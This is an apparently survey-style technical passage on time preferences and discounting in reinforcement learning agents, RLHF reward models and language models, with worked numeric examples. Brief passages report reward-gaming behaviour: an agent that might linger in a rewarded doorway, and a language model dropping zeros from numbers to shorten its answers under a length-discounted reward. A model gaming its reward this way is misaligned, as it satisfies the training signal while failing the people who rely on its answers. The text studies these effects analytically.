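Chang (2026), in *Portfolio Optimization under Recursive Utility via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an investment agent with Epstein-Zin preferences on the prices of 110 South Korean exchange-traded funds. A trading program consumes nothing, so Chang treated a share of its wealth as notional consumption. Over ten test periods, the agent had an average Sharpe ratio of 2.07, compared with 1.22 for an agent that maximized a discounted sum of returns. But Chang trained each agent only once per period, and the results varied widely. Dividing the money equally among the funds also did better than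 either agent, with Sharpe ratios of 2.3 to 2.7.

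## Agents with additive values and changing discount rates

An agent can value a reward stream as a sum over periods even if its discount rate changes. Such an agent may need to know how much time has passed, but unlike many of the agents in the previous section, it doesn't need to remember its past rewards. It may also disagree later with its earlier plans.

### Two properties of discount weights

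A discount function D(t) gives a weight for each delay. Some agents' weights also depend on the date, and describing them takes a discount kernel D(s, t), the weight that an agent gives at time s to a reward at time t. Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, classify kernels by two properties:

- Multiplicativity: D(s, t) = D(s, u) × D(u, t) for any time u between s and t.
- Time homogeneity: D(s, t) depends only on the delay t − s.

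A kernel can be multiplicative without being time-homogeneous, and vice versa. If it is both, then it is exponential under mild technical conditions. For an agent with a fixed utility function, multiplicativity amounts to Halevy's time consistency, and time homogeneity amounts to time invariance.

| Kernel D(s, t) | Multiplicative | Time homogeneous | D(0, 1) × D(1, 2) | D(0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
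| 0.9^(t − s) | Yes | Yes | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| (1 + s)/(1 + t) | Yes | No | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/(1 + t − s) | No | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 1/(1 + (1 + s)(t − s)) | No | No | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The Bellman relation values a stream backward, one step at a time. Suppose the only reward is 12 on day 2. With the second kernel, it is worth 8 on day 1 and half of that, 4, on day 0, which agrees with the direct calculation of 12/3. The recursion works, but the daily discount factor changes from 1/2 to 2/3, so the best action in a given situation can depend on the date. The recursion fails for the third kernel, the hyperbolic function, as an earlier section showed. Here it gives half of 6, or 3, instead of the correct 4. With the fourth kernel, the recursion fails and the best action can also depend on the date.

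Ko and Huh's summary that losing either property invalidates recursive methods is therefore too strong. If the kernel is multiplicative, recursive methods still work once the date is added to the state.

### Where changing rates come from

An agent might discount a reward only because something could prevent it from collecting the reward. If the danger is constant and known, the agent discounts exponentially. If the danger is constant but unknown, the agent has to average several exponential functions, as in the earlier example of a promised reward with two possible survival rates. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) describes a result that Peter Sozou published in 1998. If the hazard rate, the risk per unit of time, has an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of surviving to time t is exactly 1/(1 + kt).

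Survival is also evidence about the danger. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, derive how the expected hazard rate falls as the agent survives. If k is 0.1, the expected rate starts at 0.1 and drops to 0.05 after ten periods. At that point, the agent should weight a reward delayed by t by 1/(1 + 0.05t). Updating this way gives the agent a multiplicative kernel. If it still used 1/(1 + 0.1t) after ten periods, its kernel would be time-homogeneous, but it would be ignoring the evidence from its survival.

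In another example, from financial markets, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, take the weight for a future date from today's price of a bond that pays $1 on that date. The price reflects the interest rates that investors expect until then, which can change over time.

An agent's discount rate can also change when it serves several principals, meaning people or objectives whose values it combines. The earlier pair had discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 and constant, equal weights. The ratio of each period's average discount weight to the previous period's rises from 0.70 to about 0.76, then 0.81, and approaches 0.9, because the impatient principal contributes less and less to the average.

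### Serving principals with different discount factors

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates the problem with an agent that chooses between work and play every day. A day of play earns 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work earns 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals:

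| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work every day | 3.18 |

The agent plays on the first day and plans to work from then on. On the second day the same table applies, so it plays again. If it continues like this, it follows the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that no choice of Markov rewards solves this problem in general. The theorem assumes that the principals and the agent satisfy the expected-utility axioms and dynamic consistency. It also assumes Pareto indifference, meaning that the agent is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its principals are. Every principal's preferences must affect the agent's, and the method must work for any preferences the principals might have. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's value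 is a weighted sum of the principals' values, with fixed weights.

Suppose both weights are 1, and consider two plans that start tomorrow. The patient principal is indifferent between them. The impatient principal will value the first plan 10 higher than the second tomorrow, and therefore values it 5 higher today. The agent's values for the plans must differ by the same amounts, so its discount factor must be 0.5. If instead the impatient principal is indifferent and the patient one is not, the same reasoning gives a discount factor of 0.9. The agent can't have both discount factors, but the conflict disappears if the principals have the same one.

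It also disappears if the weights can change. After each step, the agent multiplies each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor, the rule Millner and Heal derived for groups. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Another day of play followed by work is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent works as planned.

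The reward for a day of play thus falls from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125 even though the situation is the same every day, so the reward is not Markov. When the discount factors are constant, the reward depends only on the length of the history, so keeping track of time is enough. If the factors vary with the agent's actions, keeping one extra number per principal is enough.

The drawback of consistency is that the first day's preferences govern every later day. Pitis suggests a compromise called historical discounting, in which the agent mixes a share of fresh weights into the old ones at every step. In one example, the agent gradually comes to value an occasional day of play. With a share of 10 percent, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. This plan is worth 3.105 by the first day's preferences, compared with 3.2 for the best plan and 2.635 for an agent that starts afresh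 every day.

### Committed, naive and anticipating agents

Suppose an agent can take only one of three rewards: 10 today, 18 tomorrow or 33 the day after. It weights rewards by 1, 1/2 and 1/3 at delays of 0, 1 and 2 days, so today it values the three at 10, 9 and 11. Whether it takes the 10 or waits depends on how it treats its later choices.

| Agent | Today | Tomorrow | Reward | Value by today's weights |
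|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | Waits | Waits | 33 | 11 |
| Naive | Waits | Takes the 18 | 18 | 9 |
| Anticipating | Takes the 10 | | 10 | 10 |

The committed agent chooses the best plan once and carries it out. It behaves as if it kept today's weights, in which the third day counts two-thirds as much as the second, so tomorrow it values the 33 at 22 and waits. Commitment in effect replaces a time-homogeneous kernel with a multiplicative one.

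The naive agent also plans to wait for the 33, but it restarts its weights tomorrow. The 33 is then worth only 16.5, so the agent takes the 18. This is the agent that the trader in the earlier section could exploit.

The anticipating agent works backward. It knows that it would take the 18 tomorrow, which is worth 9 today, so it takes the 10. Its behavior is an equilibrium in a game between its present and future selves, because no self can do better by changing its choice while the later selves keep theirs. It gets the smallest reward, but by today's weights it does better than the naive agent.

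Foresight does not always help. In Pitis's example with a fixed last day, the anticipating agent plays every day, just like the naive one, so an observer could not tell them apart. The anticipating agent plays because today's choice has no effect on what it does later, and each day it values playing that day more than working.

### Building a hyperbolic value from exponential ones

Fedus and colleagues wanted to train an agent with hyperbolic discounting using algorithms that rely on the Bellman relation. Their method uses the fact that the average of γ^t over all γ between 0 and 1 is 1/(1 + t). For example, the average of γ² is 1/3. An agent that knows a policy's value under every discount factor can therefore average these values to get the policy's hyperbolic value. The value under each fixed discount factor satisfies the Bellman relation, so a standard algorithm can learn it.

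A real agent can learn only a limited number of values. Ten evenly spaced discount factors from 0.05 to 0.95 give a delay of 10 an average weight of 0.087, close to the correct 0.091. But for a delay of 100 they give 0.0006 instead of 0.0099. Fedus and colleagues place more of their factors near 1, which reduces this error.

They first tested the method on a choice between paths, where the number of steps in each path is the square of its reward, so a reward of 4 takes 16 steps. The hazard rate in each episode is unknown to the agent and has a mean of 0.05, which gives the path of 16 steps an expected reward of 4/(1 + 0.05 × 16) = 2.22. The hyperbolic agent estimated the values of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for exponential agents. But the agent makes only one choice per episode, so this task can't test whether it would keep to a plan.

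Fedus and colleagues then added the method to Rainbow, a strong agent for Atari video games, and the new agent did better than Rainbow in 14 of 19 games. They also trained an agent that learned the same set of values but chose actions using an exponentially discounted one from that set, and found no significant difference between the two agents. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning to predict rewards over several horizons at once, which can help a neural network represent the game better, rather than from choosing actions by hyperbolic discounting.

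Schultheis and colleagues object that the agent's value function and policy do not change with time. In Pitis's example, the best plan is to play on the first day and work every day after that. But the situation looks the same every day, so a policy that doesn't depend on elapsed time must give the same odds of playing every day and can't carry out the plan. Moghimi and colleagues add that the agent's objective "resets at every time step", so its policy may not be the best one for any fixed objective.

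The agent's behavior also depends on how it learns its exponential values. Fedus and colleagues use Q-learning, a standard algorithm that values an action as if the agent will choose as well as possible afterward. If each value is based on the best later choices for its own discount factor, the agent is naive. In the example with rewards of 10, 18 and 33, the values with gammas below about 0.55 are based on taking the 18, and the rest on waiting for the 33. The average value of waiting is 11.9, more than any single plan is worth, so the agent waits and then takes the 18 tomorrow. If every value is instead based on the choices the agent will really make, waiting is worth 9 and the agent takes the 10, like the anticipating agent.

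### Policies that depend on elapsed time

Schultheis and colleagues make both the value function and the policy depend on time. Their agent weights each future reward by the chance of surviving until then, given that it has survived so far, so its kernel is multiplicative and it keeps to its plan. They derive a continuous-time version of the Bellman equation with a changing hazard rate, and train a neural network to satisfy it at randomly chosen states and times.

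Moghimi and colleagues also show that the ordinary hyperbolic function is unsuitable for tasks that never end. A reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit. They avoid this by fixing the length of the task or by keeping the ratio of successive weights below a fixed number less than 1.

Moghimi and colleagues apply a time-dependent policy to Fedus's set of exponential values. After t steps, their agent multiplies the original weight on each value by γ^t and rescales the weights so they add up to 1. The same rule keeps a group of principals consistent. It makes the agent committed, like the earlier one with calendar weights.

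A grid example shows how much the discount function can matter. An agent chooses among six targets, whose rewards it discounts for delays of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 steps. The fourth target pays 20 for certain. Each of the others pays one of two equally likely amounts: 40 or 0, 70 or 0, 40 or 10, 70 or 20, and 40 or 30, in order of distance. Three attitudes to risk and two discount functions lead to six different choices:

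| Attitude to risk | Best target, exponential with gamma 0.8 | Best target, hyperbolic 1/(1 + t) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 1 |
| Moderately averse | 3 | 5 |
| Strongly averse | 4 | 6 |

All six agents would rank reward streams without risk by a discounted sum. Compared with exponential discounting, hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target and the risk-averse agents choose more distant ones. From the first target to the second, the hyperbolic weight falls by 50 percent and the exponential weight by 36 percent. From the fifth to the sixth, the hyperbolic weight falls by only 17 percent and the exponential weight again by 36 percent. The hyperbolic function is steep over the early gambles the risk-neutral agent is choosing between, and flatter over the safer, more distant targets the risk-averse agents prefer.

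In another experiment, an investor could buy one goal halfway through 30 periods and another, twice as valuable, at the end. A risk-neutral hyperbolic agent bought the early goal in 44 percent of simulations, compared with 28 percent for an exponential agent with a gamma of 0.99. Moghimi and colleagues see this as a sign of preference reversals. But rewards arrive on only two dates, and an exponential agent with a gamma of about 0.977 would give them the same relative weights as the hyperbolic agent does. The difference is therefore due to steeper discounting between those dates rather than a changing rate.

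The largest test used 50 Atari games. The agent had ten discount factors, and the comparison agents differed in how they discounted and whether they had a clock:

| Comparison agent | Has a clock | Games in which the committed agent did better | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic weights that restart at every step | No | 39 | 18.1% |
| Hyperbolic weights that restart at every step | Yes | 33 | 8.0% |
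| Ten exponential values, acting on the one with the largest gamma | No | 36 | 17.0% |
| One exponential value, gamma 0.99 | No | 40 | 51.3% |

The second row is the best evidence that the changing weights help, because both agents had the same information. The smaller advantage in that row suggests that part of the gain in the first row comes from the clock. Neither exponential agent had a clock, so the last two rows don't show that hyperbolic discounting is better than exponential discounting. Moghimi and colleagues trained each agent three times per game, for a fifth of the usual number of frames. They also scored the agents by clipped rewards, which are limited in size, rather than by the hyperbolic value that the committed agent was trained to maximize.

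An agent can use several discount factors without having a changing time preference. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) trained an agent to predict the undiscounted total of its rewards by choosing how to weight ten discount factors in each state. On three small grid tasks given in sequence, it did about as well as agents that used the best single factor for each task. In about half of the runs, though, the agent favored factors on the last task that performed worse on their own. The agent uses the discount factors to learn, so its changing weights are not evidence that it values later rewards less.

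### Pontryagin's principle and equilibrium policies

Ko and Huh use Pontryagin's principle from control theory instead of the Bellman relation. The principle relies on the marginal value of the state, which for an investor is how much one more dollar of wealth would add to the value of the future. Suppose that amount is 0.5 and the utility of consuming c dollars now is 2√c. The investor should choose c to maximize 2√c − 0.5c, which gives c = 4.

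The method first trains a rough policy in a simulator. To act, the agent simulates many futures from its current state, with discount weights that start from the present moment. For each future, it calculates how a small change in the current state would affect the discounted total. It averages these results to estimate the marginal value, then chooses an action as the investor did.

The simulated futures follow the rough policy, so the agent takes its later behavior as given instead of assuming that it will carry out the plan it prefers now. The method approximates the optimal plan if the kernel is multiplicative, and the choices of an anticipating agent otherwise. Ko and Huh prove that the result is close to the exact solution if the rough policy is already nearly right and the estimates are accurate.

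They tested one problem for each way of departing from exponential discounting and compared the learned actions with reference solutions. The fairest comparison is with the rough policy alone, which uses the same simulator:

| Problem | Kernel | Error of the rough policy | Error of the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering toward a target | Multiplicative only | 0.038 to 0.062 | 0.015 to 0.030 |
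| Consumption by an investor | Time homogeneous only | 0.232 | 0.003 |
| Use of a resource | Neither | 0.108 to 0.131 | 0.006 to 0.007 |

Ko and Huh's method also had smaller errors than PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, but PPO had to learn without access to the simulator's equations. Their method needs a differentiable simulator, which many environments don't provide.

*Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (Guo, Huang and Yu, 2026) gives a method for learning an equilibrium from experience without such a simulator. The method adds a correction to the reward that accounts for how the agent's later selves will behave. With the correction fixed, the problem is time consistent, and a standard algorithm can improve the policy. The method then recalculates the correction for the new policy and repeats both steps until the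 policy and the correction stop changing.

The choice between 10, 18 and 33 illustrates this. If today's self assumes that tomorrow's self will wait for the 33, today's self waits too. But tomorrow's self would take the 18, and once today's self expects that, it takes the 10. Repeating the correction changes neither choice, so these choices are the equilibrium.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on two investment problems with known solutions. One penalized variance, which can also lead an agent to abandon its plans, and the other used non-exponential discounting. The learned policies came close to the equilibrium in both, but the policies for the second problem varied noticeably more from run to run than policies trained with exponential discounting.

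## How agents trained on reward can depart from additive separability

The agents in the previous section discount in unusual ways because someone designed them to. An agent trained in the ordinary way, on a sum of rewards with a constant discount factor, may also fail to choose as if it valued that sum. Training adjusts the agent's behavior so that it collects more reward, but this doesn't guarantee that its choices will fit the formula.

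### A machine that takes two tokens

An observer has to know what an agent's rewards are to judge whether its choices fit a sum of rewards. Suppose a machine pays 10 for two tokens and nothing for one. On each of two days, an agent takes either a token or a coin worth 3, and the machine pays at the end of the second day.

| First day | Second day | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Coin | 3, 3 | 6 |
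| Coin | Token | 3, 0 | 3 |
| Token | Coin | 0, 3 | 3 |
| Token | Token | 0, 10 | 10 |

On the second day, the agent prefers a coin if it took a coin the day before, and a token if it took a token. Its ranking of the second day's items depends on the first day's item, so its choices can't be represented by assigning a value to each day's item and adding the values. The agent is still maximizing a sum of rewards. A token changes the agent's situation rather than being a reward itself, and that situation determines how much reward the next token will earn.

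An observer who sees only the items can't distinguish this agent from one that receives no payments and likes to have tokens in pairs. Economists call this an identification problem. Rawat describes identification as the question of whether the data can separate the true model from others that fit equally well.

The observer can learn more by keeping the agent's situation the same while changing its past rewards. For example, the agent could reach the second day with one token, having already received either no coins or ten. If its reward is additive and coins don't affect the machine, it should make the same choice in both cases.

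### Discount factors chosen to help learning

Designers often choose a value of gamma because it helps an agent learn, then evaluate the agent with a different value or with no discounting. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) distinguishes the guidance discount factor, which the learning algorithm uses, from the evaluation discount factor, which defines the task.

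They studied temporal-difference learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate V of each state's value. After each step, it moves the estimate toward the reward plus gamma times the estimate for the next state. Amit and colleagues prove that lowering gamma from an evaluation value γₑ to a guidance value γ has the same effect as keeping γₑ and adding the penalty

λV², where λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ)

provided one also rescales the rewards and the size of each correction. With an evaluation gamma of 0.99 and a guidance gamma of 0.9, λ is 0.05. Suppose the current estimate is 5, the reward is 1 and the estimate for the next state is 10. With the lower gamma, the correction is in proportion to 1 + 9 − 5 = 5. With the higher gamma, the rescaled reward is 1.1 and the penalty subtracts 0.5, which gives 1.1 + 9.9 − 5 − 0.5 = 5.5. Dividing by 1.1 to rescale the correction gives 5 again.

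A lower gamma therefore limits large value estimates, which are often errors when data is scarce. Amit and colleagues found in tests on random four-by-four grids that training with a lower gamma could give more accurate estimates of values discounted at 0.99, especially with small data sets. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar benefit for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. One such agent did well when gamma fell from 0.99 to around 0.95, which shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to 20. The best gamma was higher when the algorithm had other strong safeguards against error. It would be odd to interpret this difference as a change in how much anyone values later rewards.

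However, a lower gamma doesn't make an agent's preferences non-separable. If training at 0.95 succeeds completely, the agent still maximizes an additive discounted sum, but with a gamma of 0.95 instead of the discount factor its designer cares about.

Training with a particular gamma also does not ensure that the agent behaves as if it had that gamma. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes a test for agents trained with a gamma of 0, which should maximize only the current reward. In each round, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Defecting always raises the current reward but lowers the next one, so the agent should always defect. Some learning algorithms still produce agents that cooperate.

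A misleading correlation could make an agent act as if it valued later rewards, even if its training gave the next reward no weight. Suppose defecting adds 1 to the current reward and subtracts 3 from the next, and the agent repeats its previous action 90 percent of the time. When it cooperates, there is a 10 percent chance that it defected in the round before, so its average reward is −0.3. When it defects, that chance is 90 percent, so its average reward is 1 − 2.7 = −1.7. An algorithm that relies on these averages will favor cooperation, and the agent's choices will then fit any discount factor above one-third.

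### Values that depend on an irrelevant past

Most reinforcement learners use a neural network to estimate values, and errors in the estimates can make an agent's ranking of its options depend on things that should no longer matter. Delayed rewards are one cause. In *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards*, Han, Ren and colleagues (2021) consider environments that give one reward for several steps, as when a traffic system receives only the average travel time after many light changes.

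Suppose an agent takes two steps and receives the sum of their rewards at the end. The first step earns 0 or 10. The second earns 1 for turning left and 2 for turning right, so turning right is always better. But the agent learns from old recordings in which 80 percent of the left turns, and only 20 percent of the right turns, followed a first step that earned 10. This can happen when the recordings come from several earlier versions of the agent. The average total reward is then 8 + 1 = 9 after a left turn and 2 + 2 = 4 after a right turn. A network given only the second step will learn to turn left.

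Han and colleagues' remedy relies on a condition they call past-invariance. If one continuation earns more reward than another after some past, it must earn more after every past of the same length that could lead to both. A sum of rewards satisfies this condition. Han and colleagues split the estimated value into one term for the history and another for the current step. The history term is the same for every available action, so it can't affect which one the agent chooses. In simulated control tasks with rewards every 15 to 20 steps, agents with this design learned better than agents using a standard algorithm.

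Past-invariance is weaker than memorylessness because it compares only futures that are certain. If an agent's final payment is the square root of its total earnings, it should always prefer the larger of two certain future amounts, whatever it has already earned. But its choices between gambles can depend on its past. An agent that has earned nothing should prefer a certain 4, which gives a payment of 2, to an even chance of 0 or 10, which gives an expected payment of 1.58. An agent that has already earned 100 should take the gamble, because its expected payment is 10.24 with the gamble and 10.20 with the certain 4. Han and colleagues acknowledge that some rewards of this kind require the agent to consider its history, but they search only for policies that ignore it.

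*Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) notes that an agent can act optimally without memory when each reward is delayed by a fixed number of steps. The delay still makes learning harder for an agent with memory, because it has to learn to discard past states that don't matter.

Of these experiments, the one by Wang, He and colleagues (2025) in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* comes closest to testing separability. They built ten video games, each with one version that shows the player everything and another that hides part of the game. In the fully visible version, the current frame contains all the information relevant to future rewards. They trained agents with seven types of memory on these games and gave every agent a connection that let it bypass its memory.

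After training, Wang and colleagues calculated how much a tiny change in each earlier frame would alter the agent's estimates for its current actions. The effect should be zero in the fully visible games, but frames from the first two-thirds of an episode had a considerable influence in every game and with every type of memory. They call this value smearing, and suggest that the networks may have fitted the particular sequences that their own policy produced. If certain pasts always precede certain futures during training, a network can predict the future from either the past or the present.

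Wang and colleagues tested whether smearing shifts the estimates for all actions equally, which would leave the agent's choice of action unchanged. They altered recorded episodes, either by adding noise to one old frame or by shuffling the first few, and subtracted the average estimate over all actions before comparing the results. The relative estimates still shifted, and in some cases the agent's preferred action changed, sometimes long after the altered frame.

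An agent affected in this way ranks the same futures differently after two different pasts that leave it in the same situation. This is a measured departure from what a discounted sum requires. But the altered pasts were unlike anything the agents had met in training, and Wang and colleagues changed what the agents had seen rather than what they had earned. An ordinary difference in past rewards is only predicted to have the same effect. A direct test of separability would change a reward that two options share and check whether the agent's ranking of the options changes, but none of these experiments does this.

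### Reward models learned from people's comparisons

When a designer can't write down a reward, an agent can learn one from people's judgments. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A neural network, called a reward model, assigned a reward to every step. If A and B are the total rewards of two clips, the model takes the probability that a person prefers the first to be

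e^A ÷ (e^A + e^B)

If the rewards in two clips total 3 and 2, the model gives a 73 percent probability that a person prefers the first. Adding the same step to both clips multiplies every term by the same amount, so the probability doesn't change. The model therefore assumes separability rather than learning it from the comparisons. It also doesn't discount within a clip. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues say that this treats people as indifferent to when things happen in the clip, and that a discount function would also have been reasonable.

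"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes a method that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. Summing rewards over each clip was evidently good enough for that purpose, but the clips were too short to show much about how people judge longer stretches of behavior.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the comparisons also do not determine the reward for each step. If every clip lasts ten steps, adding 5 to the reward for each step adds 50 to every total and changes none of the predictions. But in a task that the agent can end early, the extra 5 per step gives it a reason to keep going. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to have an average of zero, which selects one of the many reward functions that fit equally well.

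Another mismatch arises when the agent discounts and the reward model doesn't. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) defines the reward of a whole flight as a plain sum but the agent's objective as a discounted sum. A plain sum ranks rewards of (0, 0, 10) above (9, 0, 0), but an agent with a gamma of 0.9 values them at 8.1 and 9 and prefers the second. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) avoids this by scoring clips by their discounted reward.

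People may also judge a clip by where it leaves the agent. *SP3O* (2026) cites this as a reason Knox and coauthors challenged the plain sum in 2022. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) models such judgments by valuing a clip at the sum of its rewards plus the expected value of what can follow its last state. Suppose one clip earns 4 and ends in a dead end, while another earns 1 and ends at the door of a room worth 10. Someone who looks ahead prefers the second, by 11 to 4. A reward model that assumes a plain sum can fit this choice only by giving the doorway a reward of its own, although the doorway is valuable only because it leads to the room. An agent trained on that reward might stay in the doorway. The person's preferences are still additive over the whole future.

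Another approach is to change people's judgments to fit the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught participants to calculate a path's score so far and told them not to choose a path because it looked likely to score more later. Participants then compared 50 pairs of paths by answering which had the higher score so far. If a plain sum fits answers like these, it is partly because of how the question was worded.

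*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) replaces the plain sum of rewards with a weighted sum, in which the reward for each step can depend on everything earlier in the clip. The weights add up to 1, and each depends on the whole clip, as in Wang's model of human attention in an earlier section.

Weights that depend on what happens in the whole clip can violate separability, because a step that two clips share can change which clip scores higher. Suppose the first two steps earn rewards of 6 and 1 in clip A and 3 and 3 in clip B, and the third step is the same in both. If the third step is uneventful and the model weights all steps equally, A scores higher, because its first two steps contribute 2.33 and B's contribute 2. If the third step is a crash, the model might weight later steps more heavily, using 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The first two steps then contribute 1.0 in A and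 1.5 in B, so B scores higher.

Kim and colleagues used real people's comparisons to train their model, a model with a plain sum of Markov rewards, and a third model with history-dependent rewards and an older type of network. They then trained agents on each set of learned rewards. The table gives average scores, or success rates in percent for the robot arm, along with the scores of agents trained on the tasks' own rewards:

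| Tasks | Task's own reward | Plain sum of Markov rewards | Older history-dependent model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The advantage is large in the mazes and small for the robot arm. It is at best indirect evidence that people's judgments violate separability, because the models also use different kinds of network. In addition, the scores measure how well the agents performed, not how well each model predicted people's choices.

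Kim and colleagues also leave out the weights when they train the agent, which maximizes the discounted sum of the rewards for each step. In the example with the crash, adding the rewards without weights puts A ahead of B again, by 7 to 6 over the first two steps. The agent can therefore rank options differently from the model that supplied its rewards. Each reward still depends on earlier steps, so the agent's preferences may be inseparable over what happens in the environment, though Kim and colleagues did not test this.

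Later methods use other information about the order of events. *RLAF* (2025) replaces the human judge with an automaton, a simple program that tracks which parts of a task the agent has completed. The automaton ranks clips by progress, and the agent learns its reward from these rankings. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) infers preferences from the moments when people step in to correct a robot. One version assumes that the value of the robot's behavior peaks and then falls until the person intervenes. This assumption comes from the peak-end rule in psychology, that people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. *SP3O* reports that most work in this area still assumes an undiscounted sum.

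### One score for a whole response

Developers often train language models with a single score for each response. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual setup for mathematics problems. The model writes its reasoning and answer one token at a time, where a token here means a word or part of a word. A checking program then gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected return is the probability of a correct answer.

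This score doesn't determine how much each token contributed. For a correct response of four tokens, one could assign the whole reward to the last token or 0.25 to each. The total is 1 either way, so without discounting, the two assignments give every response of that length the same value. With a gamma of 0.9, however, the correct response has a value of 0.73 under the first assignment and 0.86 under the second.

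Scoring a language model's whole output can make the values of its tokens look inseparable. If a proof scores 1 only when every line is correct, a correct third line is worth something after two correct lines but nothing after a mistake. The reward can still be additive, because the model's current state includes all the text so far.

Ayoub and colleagues used discounting to shorten reasoning. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. Suppose a short method uses 100 tokens and is right 80 percent of the time, while a longer method uses 200 tokens and is right 90 percent of the time. If γ is 0.999, the longer method has the higher expected discounted reward, 0.737 compared with 0.724. If γ is 0.998, the shorter method has the higher one, 0.655 compared with 0.603. Ayoub and colleagues prove that if γ is close enough to 1, the best policy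 first maximizes accuracy and uses length only to choose among equally accurate policies.

The researchers chose gamma by lowering it as far as they could without reducing accuracy in training. On a set of grade-school problems, the model Qwen2.5 7B used 22 percent fewer tokens with discounting, 170 instead of 218, and its accuracy stayed at 91 percent. The researchers didn't discount the final answer, because doing so slightly reduced accuracy. The model sometimes gave answers that were too short, for example by dropping zeros from long numbers.

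A shorter response is weak evidence of impatience. For a correct response of K tokens, the discounted reward γ^K is close to 1 − (1 − γ)K when gamma is close to 1, so a gamma of 0.999 works much like subtracting 0.001 from the reward for each token. Ayoub and colleagues note this interpretation. Also, the discounted reward arrives only once, so we can't tell from the model's behavior how it would combine rewards from different steps.

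A task that allows several attempts can give a reward for each one. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and to improve them over several turns. Each correct kernel scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard version. The reward for a turn was the discounted sum of its own score and all later ones, with a gamma of 0.4. But they judged each series of attempts by its fastest correct kernel.

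Ranking a series of attempts by its discounted sum can give a different result from ranking it by its best kernel. With a gamma of 0.4, scores of 1, 1 and 1 have a discounted sum of 1.56, while scores of 0, 0 and 2 have a sum of only 0.32, even though the second series contains the better kernel. Baronio and colleagues also tried rewarding each turn by the highest discounted score from then on. The sum with a gamma of 0.4 worked best with eight turns, but the maximum with a gamma of 0.8 did better with fewer turns. The final model's best kernels averaged 1.10 times the standard speed, compared with 0.85 for a model trained on single attempts.

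A sum can therefore be a good training signal for a goal that is not a sum. Baronio and colleagues chose the rule and the discount factor by comparing the kernels' speed and correctness. They didn't test whether the trained model would accept a poor kernel now for a better one later at the rate that a gamma of 0.4 implies.

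## Tests of language models choosing between sooner and later rewards

Researchers can also ask a language model directly whether it would take a smaller hypothetical payment now or a larger one later. The questions, and the formulas for analyzing the answers, mostly come from research on people. Most of these experiments estimate how steeply a model discounts, which doesn't show whether its choices fit an additive value. Some models also fail the more basic requirement of choosing the same option when its position in the prompt changes.

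### Discount rates from a single curve

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) asked nine models to choose between an immediate payment of up to $1,000 and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. They asked each model each question 100 times and looked for the immediate amount at which it chose each option half the time. Only three models passed a competence test, which required them to prefer some money to none and to value the delayed payment less as the delay grew. They then fitted a hyperbolic discount function, which values a payment x after a delay d at x/(1 + kd), so a larger k means steeper discounting. All three models discounted more steeply than people.

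*Utility Engineering* (2025) reversed this design by fixing the immediate payment at $1,000 and looking for the larger payment, 1 to 60 months away, that a model treated as equally good. GPT-4o's answers fit a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential curve poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with general ability. The main analysis left out models whose answers did not form a consistent curve.

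The hyperbolic shape alone doesn't show that these models place considerable weight on the future, although *Utility Engineering* interprets it that way. With delays in months, the hyperbolic function 1/(1 + t) gives a reward five years away a weight of 0.016, while an exponential function with a gamma of 0.99 gives it 0.547.

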